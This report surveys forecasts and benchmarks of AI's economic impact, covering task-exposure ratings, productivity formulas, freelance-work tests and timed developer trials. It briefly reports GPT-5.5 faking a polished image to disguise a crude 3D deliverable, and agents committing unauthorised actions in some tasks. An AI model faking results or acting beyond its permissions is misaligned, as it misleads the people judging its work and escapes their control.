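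Their disagreement depends partly on whether an agent can catch its own mistakes. If planning a wedding takes 100 decisions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of making no errors. If repeated checking catches nine out of ten errors, the chance of an error-free plan rises to 90%. But if half the errors come from misunderstandings that the agent repeats every time it checks, no amount of computation spent on checking can raise that chance above 61%, which is too low for the agent to be ready for the task.

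Researchers have since run similar experiments in mathematics and programming. In First Proof's October test, a scaffold built on GPT-6 Astra solved two more research problems than Astra did alone, at about fifty times the price. Those two extra solutions are the kind of preview Cotra meant. The closest example in programming is the imperfect C compiler that agents wrote.

These results show that extra spending can reveal abilities before they become cheap, but they don't resolve Narayanan's doubt. A mathematician or a program can check a proof, and a programmer can test a compiler, before a mistake does any harm. A wedding planner may not discover a mistake until the caterer fails to arrive. To test his claim, researchers would have to give agents real purchases and bookings to make, spend more on running them in stages, and count the errors that remain. If errors kept falling as spending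 rose, the date of a usable product would depend mainly on how fast the cost fell. If errors levelled off, the agent would need better training, or the experience in real organisations that Narayanan thinks can't be rushed.

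## Estimating AI's economic effect from what it can do today

An agent that costs more than the person it would replace has little effect on the economy, however capable it is. Economists who study AI therefore have to consider prices as well as capabilities. For more than a decade, many have started from a list of tasks that current technology can do, then estimated how many are worth automating.

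### From specifiable tasks to exposure ratings

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published an influential estimate of which American jobs computers could take over. They judged a sample of occupations themselves and used a machine-learning classifier to rate the rest. In a passage that Erdil quotes, they said automation depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every situation. Computers would therefore do best "when a problem can be specified", meaning that people can measure success and check it easily.

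Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated work by its exposure to language models. They used a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and sorted the tasks into three groups:

- *E0 (no exposure):* a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- *E1 (direct exposure):* a person using a chatbot could do the task at least twice as fast, at the same quality.
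- *E2 (exposure through software):* a chatbot alone wouldn't save that much time, but software built on a language model could.

A task counts as exposed whether AI would help the worker or replace them. The researchers then combined the groups into three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Average share of tasks exposed | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 15% | 3% |
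| β | E1 and half of E2 | 31% | 19% |
| ζ | E1 and E2 | 47% | 49% |

About two thirds of the exposure in the last row depends on software that developers might build later. The ratings are therefore partly a forecast, although Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when anyone would build or adopt that software.

The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and few of them knew the jobs they were rating. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters on 80.8% of them when the question was whether a chatbot alone would be enough. Two raters who picked 15% and 14% of the tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The figures imply that GPT-4 confirmed only about a third of the tasks that people had marked as directly exposed. Agreement on whether a task had any exposure at all was 82.1%, against about 50% by chance, so the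 raters were least consistent about what models could already do by themselves.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned exposure into a forecast of growth. His framework, which Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives from a result called Hulten's theorem, comes down to one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

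Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four inputs:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, according to the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.
- Only 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating. This comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
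- AI would save about 30% of the labour cost of those tasks.
- Labour makes up about half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15%.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks. If costs fall by 15%, the same money buys 1/0.85 times as much, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.8% over ten years.

The abstract of Acemoglu's 2024 draft gives an upper limit of 0.71%, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Most of the difference comes from Erdil's last step. The formula requires multiplying 4.6% by the 15% saving itself, which gives 0.69%. A saving of 15.4% would give 0.71%.

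Acemoglu expects the true figure to be lower still, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, a good decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his published estimate of the productivity gain as about 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over a decade, with GDP rising by 1.1% to 1.6% in total. GDP can rise by more than productivity if companies also invest in more equipment. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so an effect this small would be very hard to see in national statistics.

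The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% of tasks exposed, 23% of them worth automating, 15% saving | 0.7% |
| The same, but 47% of tasks exposed | 1.6% |
| The same as the first row, but all exposed tasks worth automating | 3% |
| The same as the first row, but a 30% saving | 1.4% |
| All three changes | 14% |

The 23% figure is especially questionable because it comes from a different technology, computer vision. A company may need to build a separate vision system for each task, whereas a single language model can help with thousands. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula but takes its inputs from newer research, including studies of businesses that have adopted generative AI.

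*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Changing the inputs to a formula can't fix such an omission.

### What a list from 2016 left out

Erdil accepts 0.8% as a reasonable estimate for a technology he describes as "LLMs, but better" (large language models), but he objects that AI won't fit that description in ten years. He expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks that no current system can do, which a list of present abilities excludes by definition.

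His main example is a table from a 2016 article by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, showing what AI could and couldn't do at the time. It doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities people most associated with AI by 2025. Someone who had imagined each item in the table becoming cheaper and better would not have predicted any of these abilities.

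Erdil thinks economists have repeatedly made the mistake of estimating AI's economic effect from what it could do at the time. Frey and Osborne expected computers to need explicit rules, but neural networks then learned many tasks without anyone writing rules or understanding the calculations inside them. Between 2012 and 2019, the most successful systems learned from labelled examples and were good at prediction, so economists began describing AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. That description soon became too narrow, as models learned to write text and draw pictures. Erdil considers the term "generative AI" the latest example of the mistake, because it encourages people to imagine cheaper versions of today's chatbots and image generators.

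Frey and Osborne's conclusion that tasks with measurable success are among the easiest to automate has held up better than their reasoning. These tasks are now easy to automate because developers can use reinforcement learning on them.

Some lists go out of date slowly, though. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, a list of physical tasks robots can't do would lose about 18% of its entries in ten years. Erdil's examples, by contrast, come from software, where one new training method can add many abilities at once.

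### Reasoning from the human brain

For tasks that current AI can't do at all, Erdil would start from the brain, which shows that a physical system can do them. He gives four conditions that should together be enough to build a neural network for any mental task a person can do:

1. The developer has computing power of about 10^15 operations a second to run the network, roughly what researchers estimate for the brain.
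2. The developer can spend 10^24 operations on training. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, and 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24.
3. The developer has a good enough training algorithm. It should take up much less than 100 megabytes, judging by the size of the human genome, and finding it should take far fewer than 10^45 operations. Erdil bases that limit on how much useful computation evolution could physically have done.
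4. The developer has as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Erdil argues that, for most tasks, developers already meet the first, second and fourth conditions and lack only the algorithm. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find. He estimates that people have used a total of between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, and assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between that total and 10^45.

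He expects that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three bands. There are 15 bands between 10^30 and 10^45, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. (Starting from 10^26, it would be 3/19, or 16%.) Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by that year. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more training and inference compute, and can spread the cost of training over many copies of a model.

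The brain's speed is uncertain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 operations a second when he predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. With his figure, the second condition becomes 10^25 operations. The largest training runs have passed that threshold too, so the uncertainty matters less than it might seem.

The estimate for the algorithm search is much less certain. The figure of 10^45 is a physical limit on what evolution could have used, and the real requirement might be vastly smaller. If the range ran from 10^30 to only 10^36, the first three bands would cover half of it, and the chance by 2030 would be 50%. On the other hand, the calculation counts all computation as part of the search, including what companies use to scale up existing methods. A thousand times as much scaling might not explore many new algorithms.

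The method also gives a date for human-level AI, but no estimate of growth before then. To predict which tasks AI will master first, Erdil adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are hard for computers. Evolution had a very long time to make people efficient at those tasks but did much less for scientific reasoning, so he expects AI to catch up with people sooner in scientific reasoning.

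Eloundou and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in their ratings, with less exposure in jobs that rely on science and critical thinking. AI's results in mathematics since then support Erdil's ordering. Anyone who used the ratings as a ten-year forecast would have been misled within three years, though the raters weren't trying to forecast that far ahead.

Erdil presented his approach in March 2025 as the more bullish one, but it now looks cautious compared with the *AI 2027* team's November 2026 forecast.

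### Why ability is not enough

Acemoglu's method, which is narrower in scope than Erdil's, estimates how much more an economy could produce if it adopted a known technology wherever that is profitable. It also keeps what the technology can do separate from what it costs, so a reader who disagrees with one input can change it and see the effect.

Forecasts of AI's economic effect can be far too high if they consider only what it can do, because abilities can exist for a long time without being worth using. Anthropic estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

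Better AI wouldn't necessarily have a quick economic effect on work that requires robots. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 64.9% for that model and 27.6% for Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test. Better control software might let a robot do more work per hour, but a company would still have to buy the robot.

Software faces barriers to adoption too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers attribute the gap between theoretical exposure and actual use to legal constraints, model limitations, and the need for extra software and human review. They expect the gap to be temporary. That is a reason to let the share of tasks worth automating change over time, which Acemoglu's calculation doesn't do.

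### Two tests on professional work

Researchers can also give AI professional work and compare the results with what a person produced.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people mostly do on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

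For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a person's, both unlabeled. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original test, with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

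Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the time saved by an expert who tries the model first and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes seven hours by hand and checking the model's attempt takes one hour. If a win or tie counts as good enough, the original score of 47.6% means the expert needs an average of 1 + 7 × 0.524 = 4.7 hours, which saves 33% of the time. At 74%, the expert needs 2.8 hours and saves 60%. The saving in Acemoglu's formula can therefore nearly double within months, even if no task is added to the list. If the model succeeded only one time in ten, checking would take more time than it saved.

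The second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for clients. They include architectural drawings, animations, games, music and data analysis. The projects took 29 hours on average and cost about $600 each. An AI agent receives the original brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

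The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it succeeded on were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Many agents delivered corrupted files or incomplete work, such as an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one requested.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but people who passed 2 or 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves, which would make later scores harder to judge.

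Human evaluation still seems necessary. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

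Both tests give the AI a complete brief and no further input. In ordinary jobs, people often have to work out what a client wants, ask questions and fit the work into a larger project. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more individual tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that AI can replace whole jobs.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

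The record on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly after its release. All the scores match a whole number of projects out of 240:

| Date | Best result | Model or agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus | 6 |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 |

Other recent models are well behind the record. Anthropic gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

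In February, Brand and Burnham expected this benchmark to take longer to saturate than GDPval or a third test of office work. The score has since risen tenfold, though they may still be right. Extending the first two results in log-odds would have given about 13% for November, and that trend was based on four extra projects. By the middle of the year, a log-odds line from October's score would have given about 40%, and a straight line through the percentages 24%.

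Some of the rise came from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and providing more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The extra time can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with a longer limit and more software already in place. But the comparison doesn't show how much better the older models would have done with the newer setup, because it uses their old scores.

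The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from the projects, as METR does for software, but found that the method didn't work because models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's trend would therefore have been a poor way to predict which of these projects AI could take over.

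Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects if clients always use the cheapest method that works. Much like Acemoglu's formula, it multiplies the share of spending that AI can take over by the saving on that share, but both factors come from tests.

Suppose every project is worth $600 and each attempt costs $150, the budget limit for Fable 5. With 99 successes, autoflation is 31%. But autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and a client can't always know in advance which projects will fail. A client who tried AI on all 240 projects and paid freelancers to do the 141 failures would save 16%. With only six successes, as in October 2025, doing the same would have cost 22.5% more than using freelancers for everything. In this example, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds on more than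 a quarter of projects, before counting the time spent checking its work.

An economist who measured costs in October 2025 would have been right to conclude that handing these projects to AI wasn't worthwhile, but as a ten-year forecast, that conclusion would have failed in about thirteen months. The inputs to an estimate like Acemoglu's need to change with the evidence, and the share of exposed tasks may not change the most. The 2023 ratings already counted tasks that models could speed up with the help of future software, probably including some of the work in these projects. Better models raise the share of those tasks worth automating and the saving on each.

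The results don't justify putting 41% into the formula for the whole economy. The index covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The work can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. A fixed set of old projects can't show how much of this new work appears.

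Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the models had to gather context for themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met an average of 65% of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a later round, none of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

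## The claim that existing models would transform work even if development stopped

Daron Acemoglu held AI technology fixed and forecast a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, expects a much larger effect even if the technology stops improving. gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which he wrote that AI would still "transform a substantial portion of white collar work, often unrecognizably". He expected this to take five to ten years, as people in each industry worked out how to use the models despite their limitations.

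### What the claim assumes

By September, Mollick (2026) was making the claim more strongly, writing in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". His examples were playful. Astra turned Zork, a text-only game from 1977, into a 3D adventure. Fable 5.1 used videos, photographs and catalogues to rebuild the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D, placing about 5,000 books it could identify among 27,000 shelf slots. Mollick thinks each project would have taken people weeks. He also hadn't known that Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so without being told to.

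The Blender story supports Mollick's view that people don't know what the models can do. But he chose the projects, knew the material well enough to see where the AI went wrong, and asked for second versions. He also says that the models need proper guidance. An error such as putting a book on the wrong virtual shelf does no harm, so these examples don't show how well the models would do on work that a company depends on.

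The claim has three parts, and they need different evidence:

- Existing models can do a large share of office work well enough to be worth using.
- Most people don't yet use them for it.
- Use will spread, and bring the gains with it, even if the models get no better.

The claim also depends on what "stopped" means. Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken made a bolder version of it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. As Patel (2025) quotes him, Bricken said that even if progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years, because companies could easily collect data on them. Under that version, companies could keep training models on new tasks, which is much of current AI development. Mollick's version seems to leave the models unchanged and rely on people learning to use them, so it is harder to defend.

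### How much of the ability people use

OpenAI makes a related argument without supposing that development stops. *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published a few days later, instead compared what the systems can do with how people typically use them. That report's main figures compare heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones, which measures neither gap.

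OpenAI measured the use of "thinking capabilities" by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out an answer. It looked only at subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent about two and a half times as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber. Among more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.

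A ratio like this is a poor measure of unused ability. If every subscriber doubled their use, the heavy users would still use seven times as much as the typical ones. Some of the difference must come from what people need, since a programmer has more hard questions for a chatbot than someone planning dinner. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates using more reasoning with being more productive.

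OpenAI acknowledges another problem with the comparison between countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use, ahead of many richer countries, but people who pay $20 where it is a larger share of income are probably unusually keen users. OpenAI still thinks its figures understate the overhang, because they exclude customers on its most expensive plan and abilities available only to software developers.

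Other figures in the report are closer to Mollick's point. Among people who use ChatGPT each month through a paid company account, 19% had never used its data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, although their employers had already bought these tools. Still, more than four fifths of these users had tried each one.

OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it earns more when people use its products more. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presents the sevenfold and threefold figures alongside new services from OpenAI for Countries, a programme that Osborne runs and that sells to governments. Fidji Simo, another OpenAI executive, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that 2026 was about closing the gap. The usage counts may well be accurate, but a company with nothing to sell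 might have described them as ordinary variation among customers.

Anthropic compared possible and actual use more directly in March 2026, using the 2023 exposure ratings for possible use and its own records of what people do with Claude for actual use. By those ratings, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs were within reach of a language model, but Claude covered only 33%. Coverage was highest for programmers, at 75%, and zero for 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

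Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The ratings include tasks that AI would only help with, but a task counts fully as covered only if Claude automates it, and gets half weight if Claude assists someone. If people in computer jobs used Claude as an assistant on every task within its reach, coverage would be only about 47%. Anthropic also can't see what people do with ChatGPT or other companies' models. In one way the ratings understate the gap, because they describe models from early 2023 and today's can do more.

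Even with those corrections, many possible uses would remain. One task the raters considered fully exposed was authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies. Anthropic had never seen Claude do this task, though the company agrees that a language model could speed it up. The obstacle could be the law, the pharmacy's software or the model itself.

The second part of Mollick's claim looks right if it means only that people use AI for a small share of their work. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Todd's review puts the share of work tasks done with AI help at 5.7% by the end of 2025.

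### What happened when researchers timed people

If people get much more done with AI, low use suggests that large gains remain unused. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported early evidence that they do. Programmers in its trial had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 56% less time. But this is a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included many similar examples.

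In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

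Over 246 jobs, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result were even further off.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. These are the results that METR (2026) published in February, next to the earlier ones:

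| Trial | Work | Time taken with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | one simple web server | 56% less | |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 246 jobs, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | part of 800+ jobs, 10 developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | part of 800+ jobs, 47 developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

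Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back jobs they didn't want to do that way. One participant finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

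The earlier trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits withholding jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time jobs took by about 6% overall in the second trial, but by 12% where developers had predicted a large saving. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, so the jobs they withheld would probably have shown bigger gains than the ones they submitted.

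The ten returning developers went from being slower with AI in the first trial to probably being faster in the second. This bears on the third part of Mollick's claim, but it is impossible to tell whether the change came from practice or from better models, which by then included agents that could work alone for a while. If practice made the difference, people can get more out of a model that doesn't change, whereas gains from new models would have stopped when development stopped.

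People report much larger gains when asked directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needed.

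Even the lower figures are doubtful. Respondents later estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the developers METR was timing then worked more slowly with AI. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. OpenAI's evidence that advanced features save workers time also comes from a survey of workers' own estimates.

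Results outside programming are more favorable to Mollick's claim. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance and helped less educated people most.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with a language model or with ordinary materials. AI improved the average result, but the gains went mainly to those who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers. Others gained little or did worse than they would have without it. Marks and prior knowledge didn't predict who would benefit. When the researchers gave participants diagrams of the main concepts, results became less uneven. This is some evidence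 that people could get more from existing models, although learning a subject for an experiment is very different from reorganising an office.

### Slow organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as normal technology" view, expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually everyone else adapts their habits and institutions to them. A model's test scores measure only the beginning of this process, and the pace of the later stages depends on how quickly people change.

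This view has a lot in common with Mollick's, though it sounds like the opposite. Mollick also thinks that organisations will need years to redesign their work, which is why he thinks change would continue even if the models stopped improving. The two views differ on how long the change would take and how well today's models would work at the end of it. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the effects of spreading even current abilities over three to five years as unpredictable.

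Some of the delay comes from problems that appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's self-driving cars once began honking at one another in the middle of the night after crowding into the same car park, a problem nobody would have thought to test for. Such cases are why Narayanan thinks agents will need experience inside real organisations.

Other delays have nothing to do with what the technology can do. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) gives the example of London Underground drivers, who earn nearly twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. The essay also explains why speeding up some work may do little for the whole economy. Suppose half of an economy's labour goes into writing and half into construction, and people want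 the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast, the same output takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original labour. Output can then roughly double, but no further improvement in writing can raise it beyond double.

### Missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Bricken made his prediction, thinks blaming slow organisations is mostly an excuse. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do simple work for the podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to promote. He rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who did no better at first would learn from feedback and improve over months, but the model started from scratch each time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

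Patel therefore estimated in June 2025 that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the post, agreed that mass automation was unlikely without further progress. He added, however, that a little fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers to do. If so, Patel's problems arise partly because the models lack an ability and partly because an ability they could already provide isn't being used.

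Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a sharper argument, taken partly from the researcher Steven Byrnes. Companies hire people all the time, and skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once. An AI that could do a person's job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already worked well. Patel concludes that if companies aren't rushing to take on AI models, the models can't do the job.

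He also uses revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude by the end of that year, and revenue had more than tripled by July 2026. Revenue also understates what a product is worth to its buyers when competition keeps the price down. But revenue grew fastest after models became better at long tasks, as one would expect if models' limited ability had been holding it back.

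Patel's comparison is strongest against the idea that existing models could replace whole employees. Mollick's claim is about people reorganizing their work around a tool with known faults, which takes more effort than hiring someone.

### Reliability as an ability

Tasks that a model can do but sometimes gets wrong are the hardest to classify. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, and a clerk spends ten minutes on each, or about 167 hours in total. A model handles 95% of them correctly, and each mistake takes four hours to fix. Fixing its 50 mistakes takes 200 hours, so the company is better off with the clerk. If the model handles 99% correctly, fixing its ten mistakes takes 40 hours, and the company saves 127 hours.

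Companies would be right not to use a model that scores 95% on a test of invoices, because it isn't reliable enough. Someone who saw the high score and the lack of use might well call this an overhang, but reliability is itself an ability, and a model that made a fifth as many mistakes would have an ability that this one lacks.

But the company could get the same result without a better model. An automatic check that caught four fifths of the mistakes before they did any harm would cut the 50 to ten. In this example, redesigning the work helps exactly as much as improving the model. Until one of those happens, the company will use AI little, and usage data can't show whether it is waiting for a better model or for redesigned work.

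Progress in reliability has been uneven. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, whose authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, the paper found that reliability lagged well behind accuracy and that some aspects didn't improve at all as models advanced. Small changes in data formatting could disrupt agents, and their estimates of their own chances of success were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed fairly serious safety violations, such as unauthorised actions, on 6% and 12% of tasks.

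Those failures make the first part of the claim less certain than impressive demonstrations suggest, but they don't rule it out. Companies already get useful work from unreliable people by checking it. How much checking today's models would need, and whether it would cancel out the savings, probably varies a lot with the kind of work.

### The same claim about earlier models

Mollick has made versions of this claim since 2023. When GPT-4 was new, he told McKinsey that nobody needed to wait for a future AI to see change. NAB Amplify reports him saying that another ten years of change would follow even if work on the core language models stopped immediately. In Penn Today's *The gap between open and closed AI models might be shrinking* (November 2024), he expected that integrating open models would take years even without further progress. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that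 we could stop and still "have 10 years of disruption". Axios' *AI is changing the world faster than most realize* (2025) also made this point about the models available that July.

The claim can consistently be made about each new model, because if GPT-4 was good enough to transform work, so were the models after it. But each new model restarts the ten years, so no version of the forecast has reached its end date. Companies also replaced each generation long before anyone could see what ten years of practice with it would achieve.

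The trial in early 2025 partly tests the oldest version of this claim. Two years after GPT-4 came out, the developers in the trial had better models and worked more slowly with them than without them. They were experts working on code they knew unusually well, so they may have had less to gain than most people. Patel gives a different reason for caution. He says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. People who judge a model by what it can do in a conversation may consistently overestimate how much of a job it can do.

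### Testing the claim while development continues

Researchers could test the claim on a smaller scale, without halting AI development for ten years, by separating the effect of better models from the effect of better use. They could take workers who are new to AI, give half of them last year's model and half the newest one, and then give half of each group thorough training and a redesigned way of working. If training with the old model helped as much as switching to the new one, that would be good evidence that the old model had unused ability. If training did little until people had the new model, that would support Patel's view.

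Some companies may already be running a slower version of this experiment. Anyone can keep using an open-weight model indefinitely, and a company that needs to keep its data in-house might use the same one for years. Mollick's claim implies that the company's output per worker should keep rising as its staff learn. If output per worker levelled off after a few months and rose only when the company changed models, that would be evidence against the claim.

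New companies offer another test, because they have no old processes to rebuild. If slow organisations are the main obstacle, companies founded around AI should get far more out of the same models than established ones do. They should do little better if the models lack the necessary abilities. In METR's survey, people at startups reported larger gains than others, but they may do more of the work that AI is good at.

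National statistics are a less precise test. Anthropic found no significant rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI since ChatGPT came out, and estimates that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Large changes in these figures would refute the idea that AI has little effect on work, but they wouldn't show what would happen if development stopped, because the models kept improving throughout.

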